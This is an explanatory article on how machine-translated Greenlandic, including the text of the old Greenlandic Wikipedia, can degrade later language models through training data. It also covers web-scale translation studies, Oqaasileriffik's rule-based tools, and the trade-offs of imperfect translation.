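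A bachelor's thesis from the University of Greenland, *AI oversættelsespraksis* (Lorentzen, 2026), compared professional Greenlandic translations of a few texts with translations of the same texts by ChatGPT or Nutserisoq.gl, the newspaper *Sermitsiaq*'s translator. The machine translations often contained more errors. The systems had particular trouble with sentence structure and connecting words, and did not identify what kind of text they were translating. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but the wrong connecting words can make a text hard to follow even if every word in it is real.

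Greenlandic is difficult for these systems partly because of how it builds words. The name *Oqaasileriffik* means "place where one deals with words". Its language technology division is called *Oqaaserpassualeriffik*, "place where one deals with lots of words", with the part meaning "lots of" inside the word. Speakers can build so many words this way that a collection of Greenlandic text will contain many of them only once or not at all.

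Under the committee's decision, the remaining articles moved to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial versions of its projects. The Greenlandic Wikipedia could return if enough people wanted to write it. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the Wikipedia in Nawat, spoken mainly in El Salvador, left the Incubator in January 2026 after 16 years. It had been dormant for much of that time, until a group recruited and trained contributors.

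### How bad text gets back into a model

Mistakes in published text can reach later models in four steps:

1. Someone has a model that knows little Greenlandic translate an article, and publishes the result.
2. Software that collects web pages for training copies the article, usually with nothing to show that a machine wrote it.
3. A developer trains a new model on the collection, which makes the mistakes more probable along with everything else in the text.
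4. People publish what the new model writes, and the collecting software copies that too.

The same amount of machine text does far more damage in a small language. Suppose people have written 4 million words online in one language and 10 billion in another, and software then adds a million words to each. Machine text would make up 20 per cent of the online text in the first language and 0.01 per cent in the second.

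Suppose also that a model gets 30 per cent of its text wrong even when trained only on good text, because it has had too little of the language to learn from. The first million machine-written words then contain 300,000 faulty ones, which is 6 per cent of the small collection. If the next model copies mistakes at the rate they appear in its training text, it gets about 34 per cent wrong, which is the 6 per cent it copies plus 30 per cent of the rest. After another million words are added, the third model gets about 37 per cent wrong. With the large collection, the error rate would stay at 30 per cent.

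In this example, most of the mistakes still come from the model's own weakness, and the loop adds only a few percentage points each time. If the second model's own error rate were 10 per cent instead of 30, it would get only about 15 per cent wrong despite the bad training text. The loop therefore slows improvement, but progress elsewhere can still make each model better than the last.

Wikipedia can do damage out of proportion to its size, because developers trust it and often repeat it several times in training. If 200,000 of the 4 million human-written words came from Wikipedia, they would make up 5 per cent of the collection, and repeating them five times would raise their share to 21 per cent. This is a good reason to close a Wikipedia full of nonsense, although developers would still have their existing copies.

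Nobody seems to have traced a mistake from the Greenlandic Wikipedia into a later model. Researchers could look for one by listing the invented words in its old articles and checking whether newer models use them more often than models trained before the articles appeared. Without such a test, the harm to Greenlandic models is likely but unproven.

Machine text can also mislead anyone who measures whether official terms are in use. If Greenlandic newspapers use an official term 20 times and never use a rival, its implantation coefficient is 1. Machine-translated articles with 60 uses of an invented alternative would lower the coefficient to 0.25, even though no Greenlander had changed how they write.

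### How much of the web is machine-translated

The best measurement covers languages other than Greenlandic and is based on old web pages. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of sentences that software had matched as translations in the Common Crawl web archive. They joined pairs that shared a sentence, so an English sentence and its Spanish and Portuguese versions, for example, became one group. This produced 2.19 billion groups containing 6.38 billion sentences in 90 languages.

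Other software then estimated the quality of the translations on a sample from five large languages, including English, German and Chinese.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences in the groups | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 |

Of the sentences that had a translation, 57.1 per cent existed in three or more languages. This figure includes the originals and excludes untranslated sentences, so it does not measure how much of the web machines have translated. Only 9.4 per cent of all English sentences in the archive, and 17.5 per cent of French ones, had a translation.

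Thompson and colleagues infer that most translations of sentences that appear in many languages were made by machines, because translation quality falls as the number of languages rises. Such translations make up more of the translated text in smaller languages. A translated sentence appeared in 4.0 languages on average in the ten languages with the most text, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least.

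The subject matter also changes with the number of languages a text appears in. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and classed 22.5 per cent of those that appeared in two languages as conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1 per cent of those that appeared in eight or more. When the researchers looked up 100 of these sentences, most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that websites translate such articles into many languages to earn advertising money. A model for a small language may therefore learn from a lot of bland advice as well as bad grammar.

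The inference is reasonable, but it does not give a percentage for small languages. For the 36 smallest, Thompson and colleagues had no count of all the sentences in the archive, so they could not calculate what share had a translation. The collection also probably contains too many machine translations, because the software that matched the sentences favours them over human ones. People have translated some texts, such as the Bible, into a great many languages, and religious sentences were also more common in the larger groups.

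The pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers knew of no newer public collection that would allow the same analysis. There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026. The amount of machine-translated text has very probably grown since 2020, but recent translations are better, so the share of bad text could have risen or fallen.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect their results to hold for languages that translation software did not yet support, which still included Greenlandic. In *A new Greenlandic translation program is ready to go live in 2021* (January 2020), McGwin described Oqaasileriffik's program as the first that could translate the language. Before this program, people who knew no Greenlandic could not easily produce it in bulk.

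### What the language secretariat can do

Oqaasileriffik, founded in 1998, sets Greenlandic spelling, approves new words and publishes term lists. It has also worked on language technology since 2005. Its *What is Oqaaserpassualeriffik?* explains that the tools are rule-based because of the structure of the language and because there is far too little text to train on. Linguists write down how Greenlandic forms its words, which a language model would have to learn from examples. These rules do not pick up mistakes from the web, an advantage that mattered less in 2005.

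The secretariat's spellchecker, *Kukkuniiaat*, works this way. Nunatsiaq News' *Greenlandic spell-checker launched* describes it as a program with built-in rules for word formation and grammar, rather than a word list. A list would mark many correct Greenlandic words as mistakes because nobody had entered them. The parser behind it, which breaks words into their parts and lists every possible analysis, is also used in teaching programs. According to its documentation on GiellaLT, the developers built the parser in close cooperation with a project for the Sámi languages of northern Europe and kept a similar structure, which presumably saved both projects a good deal of work.

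Developers could use the same parser to filter training data by flagging pages with an unusual number of words it doesn't recognise. Suppose a collection contains 4 million good words and 1 million bad ones, and a filter removes 80 per cent of the bad text and 5 per cent of the good. That leaves 3.8 million good words and 200,000 bad ones, so the bad share falls from 20 to 5 per cent.

Diluting the bad text instead of deleting it would take far longer. To bring a million bad words down to 5 per cent of the total, Greenlanders would have to write another 15 million good ones. At 1,000 words a day and 220 working days a year, one writer would need 68 years. Oqaasileriffik has only about a dozen staff, who also have other work.

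A parser used as a filter will miss some kinds of bad text. It can recognise every word in a sentence that makes no sense, and it would not catch the poor connecting words that Lorentzen found. If a translation program builds its Greenlandic from the same rules as the parser, its output will pass the filter however badly it conveys the original. The filter may also throw out good text with informal spelling or dialect words, which a model needs to learn how people write.

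Developers could combine it with other checks. Thompson and colleagues suggest looking for sentences that appear in many languages at once, which requires no knowledge of Greenlandic. They also cite the team behind another large web collection, which found that removing pages with common translation plug-ins eliminated most of the matched text in small languages that popular translation systems support.

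Oqaasileriffik already has searchable text collections, dictionaries and a term bank. The most useful addition would probably be a collection of Greenlandic texts that people have checked, each labelled with its author or translator, under a licence like Iceland's that lets any company use it. Developers could train on the collection and use it to train software to distinguish good Greenlandic from bad. They could also draw test questions from it instead of using machine-translated tests, which caused trouble in Iceland.

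None of this obliges a developer to act. A company that supports a hundred languages may not bother with a special filter for one with 60,000 speakers. The secretariat has even less influence over a website that publishes machine-translated articles for advertising money. Wikipedia was unusual because it had a committee that could close the site and was willing to listen.

### The case for imperfect translation

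Greenlandic is an official language, but people who speak only Greenlandic have few choices in education. In August 2026 a minister told the political party Naleraq that such students could complete only ten programmes, according to Sermitsiaq's *10 uddannelser kan gennemføres på grønlandsk alene* (2026). For them, a clumsy translation of a Danish textbook may be much better than none.

Cost is another reason. The government promised 10 million kroner (about $1.5 million) over five years for Oqaasileriffik's translation program, partly to reduce its own spending on translation, according to ArcticToday's *Greenlandic language experts hope a new tool will help speed translations*.

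Oqaasileriffik's *Why is Oqaaserpassualeriffik necessary?* argues that languages compete, and that linguists generally agree advanced language technology is the most effective safeguard against early language death. The second claim seems too strong, since no translation program can save a language that parents stop speaking to their children. But people may well use Greenlandic less if their phones and websites work only in Danish or English.

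Masaana Egede, editor-in-chief of *Sermitsiaq*, had been convinced that a computer could never learn Greenlandic. But in 2023 a Danish start-up persuaded him to try a system that translates the newspaper's articles from Danish, according to Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024). Lorentzen interviewed staff at the government's interpreting office, the broadcaster KNR, Air Greenland and Oqaasileriffik. Some valued AI translation for its speed, some used it only for ideas, and others preferred human translators. The interviewees stressed the need to check the results carefully.

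Lorentzen cites a 2023 article by Signe Ravn-Højgaard, who was impressed by how well AI translated Greenlandic into Danish but found it much worse at translating Danish into Greenlandic. Translating into Danish lets a journalist who knows no Greenlandic follow what Greenlanders write, and it adds no Greenlandic text to the web. Translating into Greenlandic for one's own use adds none either, though a reader who knows no Danish cannot check the result against the original. The loop begins only when someone publishes machine-written Greenlandic, so banning translation tools would give up most of their benefit for little extra protection.

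A newspaper that machine-translates its articles into Greenlandic is the difficult case, because translation is weaker in that direction and developers have good reason to trust the newspaper's text. If an editor corrects every article first, the newspaper can publish more good Greenlandic than it could otherwise afford. If nobody does, the mistakes will be harder to filter out than those in the old Wikipedia, because they will be mixed with some of the best Greenlandic on the web. Labelling each article as human-written, machine-translated or corrected by an editor would cost very little and let developers decide which ones to use.
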